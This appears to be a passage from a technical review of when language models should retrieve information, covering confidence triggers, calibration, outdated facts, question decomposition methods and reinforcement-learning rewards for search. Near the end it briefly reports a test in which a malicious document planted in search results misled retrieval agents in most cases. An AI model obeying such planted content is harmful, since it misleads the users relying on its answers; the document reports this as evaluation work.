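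The entropy trigger reduced searches only where the model already knew a lot. It triggered a search on 99% of the questions in HotpotQA and on every question in MuSiQue, a harder multi-hop set. On MuSiQue, the model answered 10% of the questions correctly, about the same as without search.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well each signal separated questions the model could answer from memory from those it couldn't. DRAGIN's AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.58 across the six sets, close to guessing, while average token entropy reached 0.62 to 0.74. DRAGIN's good results on some sets therefore probably come more from searching repeatedly with better queries than from searching at the right moments. The comparison may overstate how well the simple measures work, since the study reported the best of several classifiers for each.

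For commercial models, the strongest evidence comes from Sah and colleagues, who in July 2026 tested stated confidence as a trigger for retrieval on models that a third-party gateway listed as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered 3,000 questions and rated its confidence in each answer. When the rating fell below a threshold tuned for that model, the software retrieved up to five passages from a small local library and asked again. Sah and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words an answer shares with the reference.

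| Policy | F1 | Passages per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 |
| Same number of retrievals, chosen at random | 0.459 | 3.93 |
| Retrieve when stated confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 0.523 | 3.97 |

The trigger retrieved a fifth fewer passages than constant retrieval and scored slightly higher, but it used 28% more tokens because the model first had to answer every question without retrieved passages. Across 18 combinations of model and question set, Sah and colleagues found only three statistically significant differences between the two methods. Two favoured the trigger and one favoured constant retrieval.

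Part of the trigger's lead can't come from choosing when to search. On Natural Questions, the software retrieved for 98.8% of GPT-5.5's questions, yet scored 0.034 higher than constant retrieval. Skipping retrieval on the other 1.2% can change the average score by at most 0.012, so most of the gain has another cause, perhaps random variation between runs. The random policy reused answers from the constant-retrieval and no-retrieval runs, so the same cause may inflate the trigger's lead over that policy.

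The trigger did significantly worse than constant retrieval in only one case, because Gemini was confident in wrong answers. Gemini's threshold was 1.0, so the software skipped retrieval only when the model stated complete confidence. That happened on more than half of the Natural Questions set, where the trigger scored 0.368, compared with 0.415 for constant retrieval.

### When choosing pays off

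Adaptive retrieval may look efficient only because it is compared with a method that retrieves more text than it needs. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) therefore compares confidence triggers with the best simple policy that reads no more passages on average. The simple policy could retrieve the same number of passages for every question or retrieve only for randomly chosen questions. The paper tests Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on about 2,000 questions in each of seven settings, with a trigger based on the average log-probability of the closed-book answer.

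When retrieval was limited to an average of half a passage per question, the trigger beat the simple policy in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. Some questions had to go without a passage, and confidence helped identify which ones. With one passage or more per question, most of the advantage disappeared. It remained substantial only in two of the four settings that searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, where retrieval often turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

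Dong and colleagues prove why harm matters. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of questions that retrieval turns from wrong to right, and $\rho^-$ the share that it turns from right to wrong. With no limit on retrieval, a perfect choice between memory and retrieval beats the better of the two fixed policies by exactly

$$\min(\rho^+, \rho^-)$$

A trigger can be more accurate than always retrieving only by skipping retrieval when it would turn a correct answer wrong. When each question came with its own small pool of relevant passages, retrieving five passages did this for only 2.1% to 3.7% of questions, so no trigger could gain much. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and the Wikipedia index, retrieval corrected 14.7% of answers and made 13.2% wrong. The confidence trigger skipped retrieval for 61% of questions and gained about five of the 13 available points of accuracy over always retrieving. *Decide Then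 Retrieve* (2026) likewise found that retrieval lowered accuracy on questions where the model was already fairly certain.

Confidence is much less useful for deciding how much to read than for deciding whether to read at all. Among questions whose result changed with the first passage, low confidence separated those the passage helped from those it harmed with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. For the step from one passage to five, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.58. A closed-book answer can suggest that the model lacks a fact, but it gives little evidence of whether the first passage supplied it. In two of the seven settings, the search engine's similarity scores were much better than confidence at predicting the benefit of reading more.

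The trigger also takes time, because the model must first answer without retrieval. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this closed-book answer took 107 milliseconds, while retrieving one Wikipedia passage and answering from it took 132. The trigger would be faster than always retrieving only if it skipped more than $107/132$, or 81%, of the searches. When Dong and colleagues compared policies that took equal time, the trigger kept its lead in only three of the seven settings.

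This result depends on the fast local index, which returned a passage in 18 milliseconds. If a web search took one second, always searching would take about 1,114 milliseconds per question, and the trigger would save time once it skipped only a tenth of the searches.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

A threshold of 0.7 keeps out answers with less than a 70% chance of being right only if the model's confidence is well calibrated. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) tested what happens when it isn't. Chhikara gave three open models questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and recorded each model's answer and stated confidence before any evidence and after each of three retrievals. He then replayed these records under different rules, so that each rule was applied to the same answers and passages.

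Mistral Small 4 was so overconfident that a confidence threshold of 0.7 almost never triggered a search. On HotpotQA, it averaged 0.07 retrievals per question and got 42% right, compared with 39% without retrieval and 83% after three retrievals. The test passages always included the supporting ones, so live search would probably improve accuracy less.

Chhikara then calibrated the confidence scores by replacing each one with the share of answers at that level that were right on a separate set of questions, so a stated 0.75 might become 0.50. The software now retrieved an average of 2.44 times per HotpotQA question. It gave no answer if confidence was still below 0.7 after three retrievals, so it answered only 56% of the questions. It got 83% of those right, or 46% of all questions. On MuSiQue, it answered 7% of the questions, and the share of all questions it got right fell from 16% to 3%.

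Some of this loss comes from the refusal rule, since calibration would have looked much better if the software had answered every question after its last retrieval. Still, the test separates two quantities that a threshold treats as one. Calibrated confidence estimates whether the current answer is right, while the decision to search depends on whether the next passage will improve it.

The calibration also made Mistral's confidence less accurate after three retrievals. Before retrieval, it reduced the model's expected calibration error from 44.2 to 2.5 percentage points, but after three retrievals the error was 23.0 points with calibration and 15.4 without it. The correction was fitted to closed-book answers, where Mistral's high confidence meant little, and it kept discounting that confidence after the supporting passages had arrived. Other uncertainty measures can be too low because they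 may not rise when retrieved text contradicts the answer, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

Calibration matters less when a developer tunes the threshold on labelled questions from the same source. Calibration rescales confidence without changing which answers rank highest, so a retuned threshold triggers retrieval for the same questions. Dong and colleagues found that calibration changed none of the decisions in the 50 combinations of setting and signal they checked.

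A confidence threshold is harder to carry over to a different model or a new kind of question. When Sah and colleagues replayed their records, a threshold of 1.0 sent 99% of GPT-5.5's questions to retrieval and 63% of Gemini's. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) applied one scoring method to six question sets and found that the median score differed by up to 0.352 between them. A calibration learned from HotpotQA alone reduced that spread to 0.048. In a related task, deciding which answers to accept without human review, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) kept a threshold of 0.5 on new question sets, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 12%.

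Other results are more reassuring. Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained each trigger on one question set and tested it on the others, and accuracy usually fell by less than 4%. The number of searches changed much more and tended to rise, which protects accuracy but is less efficient. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) reports that a trigger that reads the first few tokens of a draft answer behaves predictably on new question sets, though it still recommends recalibrating on about 100 examples.

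### Facts that changed after training

If the worked example also included ten questions about facts that changed after the model's cutoff, the model would confidently give the old answer to each, so the trigger would never fire on them.

| Policy | Searches | Right answers out of 110 | Right answers minus search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Search the unsure questions | 40 | 82 | 80 |
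| Always search | 110 | 93.5 | 88 |

In the first example, always searching was no better than the trigger after costs, but now it leads by eight. Raising the threshold doesn't fix this, because the ten outdated answers are mixed in with 60 other confident ones, and the model would have to search for all 70 to reach them.

A low-confidence trigger catches some outdated answers. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested six open models of up to 9 billion parameters on questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairpersons and company owners. They used dated Wikidata records to identify which facts had changed after each model's cutoff. Measures of confidence and consistency separated changed facts from unchanged ones with an average AUROC of 0.49 to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

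Token entropy did somewhat better at finding outdated answers. When the software checked the 20% of questions with the highest entropy, it found 45% of the outdated answers, more than twice what a random check would find. At that rate, the trigger in the example would catch four or five of the ten outdated answers and get about 86 of the 110 questions right, still well below 93.5.

Information about change can help more than confidence does. Elbadry and colleagues used a simple estimate of the probability that a fact had changed:

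$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho\,(t_q - \tau)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of changes per year before the model's cutoff $\tau$, and $t_q$ is the date the question asks about. A football club that changed its coach every two years has $\rho = 0.5$, so 16 months after the cutoff there is a 49% chance that the coach is different. This estimate reached an AUROC of 0.71 on facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, without using the model.

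The same formula gives a low score to a long-serving president. Venezuela's presidency changed hands once in the 14 years before ChatGPT's September 2024 cutoff, which gives only a 9% chance of a change by January 2026. Even that can justify a search. If memory is otherwise right and a search is right 98% of the time, searching raises accuracy by about seven percentage points, more than the five needed to offset a search penalty of 0.05. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* tried a version of this idea in 2023, using predictions of how long each answer would stay true to decide when to use a newer document collection. The method nearly matched the accuracy of always using the newer collection while using it just under half the time.

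Elbadry and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' activations to detect changed facts directly. It reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 on facts it hadn't seen in training. When the software could check only 20% of the questions, the probe found 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% for the formula, 45% for entropy and 29% for a probe trained to predict whether the answer was right. In a second test with different scoring, the changed-fact probe found 66%, while triggers based on confidence, including those of SeaKR and a similar system called CtrlA, found at most 34%.

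The probe can't detect events that happened after training, so it presumably picks up signs that a change was likely, such as how long someone had held a post. The direction it found was almost at right angles to the directions for correctness and uncertainty, which helps explain why systems that read confidence from activations miss outdated facts. The study doesn't show that the models use this information when they answer.

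The test was also easier than a real conversation in two ways. Each question named a year, as in "Who coaches PSG in 2026?", though the probe kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed words about time. And every check returned the correct answer from Wikidata, so the result measures how well the probe chooses which questions to check but doesn't account for failed searches.

### Time that passes during a conversation

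A fact can also go out of date after an agent has looked it up. Suppose an agent checks a share price and the user asks about it again an hour later. The old price is still in the context, so the model may repeat it with high confidence, and a low-confidence trigger would not fire.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents account for elapsed time. They wrote example conversations for 76 scenarios, from stock trading to archive records, and had GPT-4o generate more, for a total of 1,864. Each conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again, and had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before that question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

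The score averages how often a model calls the tool when people would and how often it answers directly when people would. A model that always calls the tool gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. Adding the time to every message helped some of the larger models, but none scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often with timestamps, both when a call was needed and when it wasn't. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests they use the number of messages as a rough sign of age.

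Written reasoning made little difference. In the Qwen3 models, fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts mentioned a timestamp. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, 61% of the unnecessary tool calls came after reasoning that had favoured answering directly.

A general reminder in the prompt to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a lot but did little for most other models. Cheng and colleagues also trained several open models on people's preferences using direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred of two responses. Every trained model improved greatly on scenarios it wasn't trained on. None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters. The test covered old tool results in the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the same training would make a model rely less on outdated facts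 in its weights.

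## Self-ask and other ways of breaking a question into parts

A confidence trigger decides once per question whether to search. That decision is easy on multi-hop questions, since the entropy trigger searched on nearly every HotpotQA and MuSiQue question. But one search on the whole question may not return all the facts needed. Other methods have the model split the question into smaller ones and answer them in turn. The best known is a prompt called self-ask, which came out of research on a different weakness, that models often fail to combine facts they already know.

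### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues named this weakness the compositionality gap in 2022. To measure it, a tester asks for each of two facts separately and then asks a question that needs both. The gap is the share of cases in which the model knows both parts and still gets the whole wrong:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{cases with both parts right and the whole wrong}}{\text{cases with both parts right}}$$

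A model may correctly give the dates of a celebrity's birth and death and then get the age at death wrong (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023, *Augmented Language Models*). Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on questions that required combining two facts, and found that larger models knew more facts but were no better at combining them.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap again on newer models. Their comparison used 100 examples from each of four tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author from the book's title.

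| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |

Larger models did have a smaller gap here, though it stopped shrinking between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Two of the four tasks were arithmetic and translation, so these figures don't measure factual questions alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on purely factual questions, using 20 chains such as "the capital of Hamlet's country". Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 single-fact questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined ones, a gap of 40%. A typical error was to stop at the linking fact and answer "Denmark".

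A model can sometimes answer correctly without combining facts. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it might answer "United States" because her name and that country often appear together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses 7,232 test cases designed to exclude such shortcuts, in which the subject and the answer never appeared together in 4.8 billion documents. When the models had to answer immediately, the best of them combined known facts more than 80% of the time if the linking fact was a country, but only about 6% of the time if it was a year. Yang and colleagues also judged the dataset of Press and colleagues to be open to shortcuts, so the figures from that dataset may understate the gap.

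Models did much better when they wrote out the steps, and their performance varied less across types of fact. To answer immediately, a model has to find the linking fact in its earlier layers and use it in its later ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies of models' internals, which found that the linking fact often forms but the later layers don't use it. Once the model has written "1984", the year is part of the text in its context, and the second step becomes a simple question.

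### The self-ask prompt, line by line

Self-ask makes the model write out those steps in a fixed format. The prompt starts with a few worked examples, and the model copies their layout for the new question. Press and colleagues used a question about who was president of the United States when superconductivity was discovered. It runs like this:

| Line | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
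| "Are follow up questions needed here:" Yes. | Model | Model |
| "Follow up:" When was superconductivity discovered? | Model | Model |
| "Intermediate answer:" 1911. | Model, from memory | Search engine |
| "Follow up:" Who was US president in 1911? | Model | Model |
| "Intermediate answer:" William Howard Taft. | Model, from memory | Search engine |
| "So the final answer is:" William Howard Taft. | Model | Model |

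The fixed labels make it easy to add a search engine. Software pauses the model after each follow-up question, sends it to the engine as a query, and inserts the result as the intermediate answer. The model then continues as if it had written the answer itself.

This can increase retrieval in two ways. Writing a follow-up question is enough to start a search, so the model no longer has to choose a tool call over the first word of a direct reply. The second follow-up also includes the year 1911, which was not in the user's question. A search on the original question has to find a page that mentions both superconductivity and Taft, while each follow-up needs a page on only one of them.

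Decomposing a question and searching solve different problems. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model remembers each of two independent facts with probability 0.7, and a search finds each with probability 0.9. Suppose also that the compositionality gap is 40% when the model answers immediately and zero when it writes out the steps.

| Method | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| Answer immediately from memory | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 29% |
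| Self-ask, both facts from memory | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |
| Self-ask, search for the first fact only | 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% |
| Self-ask, search for both facts | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |

Breaking a question into parts adds 20 points without any searches. Searching adds another 32, with 14 from the first search and 18 from the second. The second search adds more because it is less often wasted on a chain of reasoning that already contains an error. An agent that searches once and fills in the rest from memory therefore misses the larger gain.

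The Decoder's *New prompt method lets GPT-3 answer questions better* reports that in the original tests, self-ask beat both direct prompting and ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and that adding Google search improved it further. Self-ask also narrowed the compositionality gap, and closed it for some GPT-3 models. Scores were still low. The best published results with search were 40.1% exactly right on 2WikiMultihopQA and 15.2% on the two-fact questions in MuSiQue.

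### ReAct and IRCoT

Two other methods from late 2022 also mixed reasoning with retrieval, but they differ in what triggers a search. In ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the model alternates between free-form thoughts and actions it chooses itself, such as searching Wikipedia for a name or finishing with an answer.

ReAct was not clearly better than reasoning from memory. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, got 27.4% of HotpotQA questions right with ReAct and 29.4% by reasoning without any tool. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, ReAct scored higher, at 60.9% against 56.3%. In a sample of wrong HotpotQA answers, invented facts caused 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. ReAct's failures came mostly from faulty reasoning, often a loop of repeated steps, and in 23% of cases from searches that returned nothing useful.

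The best result on FEVER, 64.6%, came from a method in which the model answered from memory up to 21 times and the software switched to ReAct only when fewer than half of the answers agreed, a sign of low confidence.

IRCoT, from Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues' *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022), searches at every step instead of letting the model decide when to search. Software first searches with the question itself. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, which the software uses as the next query, and this repeats until the model gives an answer or eight steps have passed. One of the paper's questions is in what country Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, was manufactured. Its Wikipedia page doesn't give the country, so the model has to work out that Mack Rides built it before a search can find the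 answer.

Compared with a single search on the whole question, IRCoT's extra steps raised GPT-3's score for word overlap with the reference answer by 7.1 points on HotpotQA, 13.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 7.1 on MuSiQue. On a fourth dataset, IIRC, IRCoT found many more of the relevant paragraphs but the answers didn't improve, probably because GPT-3 already knew the facts.

Current search agents learn to break questions into parts during training, so they no longer need a prompt full of examples. Search-R1 and a similar agent, ASearcher, follow a pattern of thinking, searching and answering. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes later agents that add steps for refining or judging what they find. The chains have also become much longer. IRCoT stopped after eight steps, while *AREX* (2026) allows its agent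 300 turns per question.

### The Google Research study

The early papers mostly compared their own method with weak alternatives. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues at Google Research ran a broader test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (2023). In 342 experiments, they tried five ways of prompting a model to use tools, including self-ask and IRCoT, on four models and four datasets. They wrote new worked examples for every method, gave each one access to the same Google search tool, and compared the methods with several prompts that used no tools.

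Search mostly didn't help. The table shows self-ask's scores on MuSiQue, averaged over prompts with three, five and seven worked examples. Scores measure word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 100. In the last column, the model first condensed each search result into a short answer.

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning, no search | Self-ask, no search | Self-ask with search | Self-ask with condensed search results |
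|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 33.4 | 25.1 | 22.1 | 22.0 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 23.8 | 6.7 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| Flan-UL2 20B | 15.9 | 11.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 |

Plain reasoning without search matched or beat every version of self-ask in three of the four rows. Search raised the 62-billion-parameter model's self-ask score, but the self-ask format had already lowered that model's score by 17 points. Tools also made prompts five to ten times as long across all the methods.

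In a sample of 50 wrong answers, about 60% of the errors on search tasks came from a bad query, 30% from poor reasoning over good results, and only 10% from bad search results. Breaking a question into parts turns one query into several, which gives these models more chances to write a bad one.

The study has limits that make search look worse than it is. Jacovi and colleagues note that the test questions may have leaked into the models' training data, which would favour answering from memory, and most runs used only the top search result. None of the datasets targeted recent facts. All four models predate the training that teaches current models to call tools. In a 2024 summary, *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)*, Jacovi called such training more promising than prompting with examples. The study is therefore good evidence against self-ask as a simple add-on to a model that hasn't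 been trained to call tools, but weak evidence about current agents.

### Decomposing compared with searching more

On questions about changing facts, however, self-ask did worse than a simpler method called FreshPrompt. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on 500 questions written for the test, many about recent events. FreshPrompt sends the user's question to Google once, unchanged, and puts the results in the prompt with their dates, the newest last. GPT-4 got 28.6% right without search, 47.8% with self-ask and search, and 75.6% with FreshPrompt.

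That looks like a heavy defeat for decomposition, but FreshPrompt also gave the model ten pieces of evidence. The researchers tested a version with only one, which makes a fairer comparison. These are GPT-4's scores on questions without a false premise:

| Method | One-fact questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 27.2% | 25.9% |
| Self-ask with search | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| One search, one result | 66.8% | 46.3% |
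| One search, ten results | 81.3% | 66.7% |

With one result, the single search did worse than self-ask on multi-hop questions and far better on one-fact questions. With ten results, it did better on both. So part of the benefit of decomposition is that several queries retrieve more text, which a longer list of results can also provide. The table can't isolate the effect of splitting the question because the self-ask prompt and FreshPrompt also differ in their worked examples and in how they present results.

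The clearest attempt to do that with a more recent model is Shaikh's *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026), which removed one part at a time from a search pipeline built on Qwen2.5-7B. The pipeline splits the question into sub-questions, searches for each, re-sorts the results with a second model, and answers. Shaikh tested it on 5,000 HotpotQA questions.

| Version | Exactly right | Time per question |
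|---|---|---|
| One basic search on the whole question | 43.1% | 0.5 s |
| One search on the whole question, results re-sorted | 51.9% | 2.5 s |
| Split the question, search for the first part only | 46.1% | 5.4 s |
| Split the question, search for the first two parts | 52.9% | 5.6 s |
| Full pipeline, up to five searches | 53.2% | 5.6 s |

Shaikh attributes most of the gain to repeated searching, because limiting the pipeline to one search lowered the score by 7.1 points. But that version searched only for the first sub-question, so it never looked for the second fact. The fairer comparison is with the second row, where the system ran one search on the whole question. Compared with that single search, splitting the question and searching several times added only 1.4 points and more than doubled the time.

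HotpotQA probably understates what decomposition can do. Its test version supplies ten candidate paragraphs per question, two of them relevant, so one search has a good chance of finding both. Shaikh's pipeline also wrote all its sub-questions before searching. That works for a comparison, such as which of two films is older, but when the second question depends on the answer to the first, a sub-question written in advance lacks the name found in the first step and can miss the relevant passages. The system in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) therefore splits comparisons in advance and writes the sub-questions for all other questions one at a time.

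In *TRACE* (2026), adding decomposition to an agent that searches digital archives raised the share of relevant sources among its top ten results by 8.9%, more than any other component. Nearly all of the improvement was on multi-hop questions, where the evidence was harder to find. This result doesn't show whether the agent's answers improved.

The quality of the split matters too, and small models are poor at it. *SEARCH-R* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to break questions into parts, and its 23.9% relative advantage in answer score disappeared when models without that training did the job from the same prompt. *FutureMind* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead had a larger model write the search plan for a smaller one. This beat Search-o1, a method in which the model decides when to search as it reasons, and the smallest models gained most. However, the planned version could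 also run several searches in parallel, so the plan may not account for all of the gain. When a plan was too complex for the small model, the model lost track of it.

### Where decomposition falls short

With self-ask, the model still decides whether to search, because it can write in the first line that no follow-up questions are needed. A model that is wrongly confident that it can answer can therefore skip the search, just as it would without the prompt. In the Google Research study, the two versions of self-ask used search on only 80% and 73% of questions, although the researchers had chosen datasets on which search should help. The other prompts that left the choice to the model used a tool more than 92% of the time.

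A model can also answer a sub-question from memory. Self-ask with search prevents this as long as the engine returns something, but in Jacovi and colleagues' version the model wrote the intermediate answer itself whenever a search failed. Nothing makes a modern agent search for every fact in its reasoning. Asked about the spouse of Venezuela's president, it might split the question correctly, fill in "Maduro" from outdated memory, and run one search for Maduro's wife, which would return a reliable page about the wrong person.

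Such errors carry forward because each follow-up question builds on the previous answer. One question in the Google Research study asked which administrative area contains the place where the radio station KPRM is licensed. The reference answer is Hubbard County. The model first answered Houston, then asked what contains Houston and what contains Texas, and ended with "The United States". In a similar case from Trivedi and colleagues, GPT-3, working from memory, named the wrong performer of an album and so got the wrong birthplace and the wrong castle. If each step is right 90% of the time, a chain of two steps succeeds 81% of the time and a chain of four only 66%.

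That example also shows a model asking too many questions. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that reasoning models often took more steps than a question needed. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 70% of the time on questions that require an implicit inference, but less than 20% of the time on questions with a clear linking fact. For an agent that searches at each step, every extra step is an unnecessary search and another chance to make a mistake.

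A model can find every fact it needs and still fail to use them. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports that, on scientific multi-hop questions, GPT-5 tended to miss evidence entirely, while Mistral models were good at finding the right documents but poor at using them among distracting ones.

Decomposition helps least when a single fact is out of date. "Who is the president of Venezuela?" can't be broken into simpler questions, so a model following the self-ask format can truthfully write that it needs no follow-up, then answer "Maduro" from memory. This may be why self-ask did so much worse than a single search on the one-fact questions in *FreshLLMs*, though Vu and colleagues don't report how often self-ask searched. IRCoT avoids the problem because its software searches with the original question before the model writes anything.

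## Rewards that teach a model when to search

Self-ask prompts and confidence triggers leave a model's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning can change how often the model chooses to search, but the obvious rewards make it search too much or too little. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, as in Search-R1, a small model learns to search on almost every question. If every search lowers the reward, the model searches less on all kinds of questions, including those it can't answer from memory.

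Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded both problems in *SAAS*. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it was searching before almost every answer by training step 50. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. When they added a fixed penalty for searching, accuracy fell below the unpenalized run's, and training collapsed around step 250.

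In theory, such a penalty should do as little harm as MMSearch-R1's deduction. If each search lowers the reward for a correct answer by 0.05 and one search leads to a correct answer 80% of the time, the model earns more by answering from memory only if it would be right more than 76% of the time.

The model may search too little because it learns to search less on questions it can answer, then carries that habit over to questions it can't. Questions that every attempt gets wrong give no training signal, so the penalty affects training only through questions the model can answer. This is an inference, but it fits several of the results below.

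### AdaSearch

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, first measured how much Search-R1 over-searches. The 7-billion-parameter version searched on every question in seven standard test sets. When they told it to answer without searching, it still got 27.6% of the questions right, so its memory would have been enough for those.

Their method, also called AdaSearch, trains the answering and the decision separately:

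1. The model attempts each training question ten times from memory and five times with a search engine. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Training compares attempts only with others of the same kind, so better results with search don't discourage the model from practising recall.
2. The trained model answers each question from memory several more times. If at least half of the answers are right, the question gets the label "yes", meaning that memory is enough. Otherwise it gets "no".
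3. The model then learns to predict this label. It reasons in writing about whether it knows the answer, says yes or no, and earns 1 if it matches the label.

When the model is used, it first decides whether to search. The software then prompts it either to search or to answer from memory, leaving out the reasoning behind the decision.

Training needs no search penalty because the label comes from the model's own success rate. A model that says "yes" too often loses reward whenever that answer is wrong. The judgment is an output that training can grade and software then carries out, which addresses the gap between recognising a need to search and acting on it.

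Lin and colleagues compared AdaSearch with three other ways of discouraging searches, all on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One subtracted 0.05 from the reward for a correct answer for each search. Another added a bonus of 0.5 when the model searched on questions it had mostly failed before training, or didn't search on the rest. The third was IKEA, by Huang and colleagues, which rewards both correct answers that use few searches and failed attempts that included a search.

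| Training reward | Exactly right | Searches per question | Memory was enough when the model didn't search | Searched on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only (Search-R1) | 38.1% | 1.64 | It almost always searched | 98.5% |
| Minus 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 0.77 | 36.1% | 43.3% |
| Bonus for matching a fixed label | 34.1% | 1.00 | 42.0% | 83.6% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 0.88 | 45.0% | 97.0% |
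| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 1.08 | 45.1% | 100% |

Under-search is clearest in the model trained with the flat penalty. When it skipped the search, its memory was good enough only 36% of the time. The last column comes from a separate set of questions that have no known answer. Searching couldn't have settled them, but a model that answers more than half of them without searching is treating its memory as sufficient when it can't be.

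AdaSearch also skipped many searches it needed. Averaged over the test sets, it got more than half of the questions it answered from memory wrong. Searching might not have fixed all of these errors, since even the model that always searched got only 38.1% right.

Some of this error comes from the threshold used to set the labels. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 55% of the time from memory and 85% of the time after searching. Under the earlier rule, the model should search unless the penalty for searching exceeds 0.30 of the value of a correct answer. AdaSearch instead labels the question "yes", meaning the model can answer it from memory, because 55% is above its threshold of one half. When Lin and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9, searches rose from 1.08 to 1.21 per question and accuracy rose from 36.0% to 36.8%.

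AdaSearch makes 0.56 fewer searches per question than Search-R1 but is 2.1 points less accurate, so it is worth using only if a search costs more than about 4% of the value of a correct answer. At one cent per search, a correct answer would have to be worth less than about 27 cents. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold rises to about 19%.

Searching less also exposed the model to fewer harmful documents. When Lin and colleagues planted a malicious document at the top of the first search results, the attack succeeded on 91.7% of questions against Search-R1 and 76.7% against AdaSearch. Search-R1 searched on 97% of those questions and AdaSearch on 80%, so AdaSearch seems to have been about as easy to mislead once it had read the malicious document.

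### How to score search decisions

Lin and colleagues judge decisions with a search-decision F1 score:

$$\text{F1}_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of questions answerable from the model's memory among those where it did not search, and $R$ is the share of questions where it did not search among those answerable from its memory. AdaSearch scored 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for the fixed-label bonus, 47.7% for IKEA, 47.3% for the flat penalty and 0.1% for Search-R1.

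This formula leaves out useful searches, so the score favours models that search little. When Lin and colleagues raised the flat penalty per search from 0.05 to 0.25, F1 rose from 47.3% to 48.7% even though accuracy fell from 33.2% to 32.1%. When they raised AdaSearch's label threshold to 0.9, F1 fell from 54.0% to 46.2% even though accuracy rose.

The published scores for models that never search also don't match the formula. Such a model has an $R$ of 1 and a $P$ equal to its accuracy. For the model trained without search, this gives an average F1 of about 36% over the seven test sets, but the paper reports its accuracy, 23.1%, instead. AdaSearch's lead over that model is therefore about 18 points, not 31.

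Balanced accuracy is a better measure because it gives equal weight to questions that need a search and questions that don't. AdaSearch scored 76.3%, the fixed-label bonus 74.0%, IKEA 70.3% and the flat penalty 69.7%, compared with the 50% that always searching would score.

### IKEA's two bonuses

Lin and colleagues' version of IKEA allows at most three searches per question and gives a badly formatted attempt a reward of −1. A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus that shrinks from 0.2 with no searches to 0 with three. A wrong answer earns 0.05 if the model searched and 0 if it didn't.

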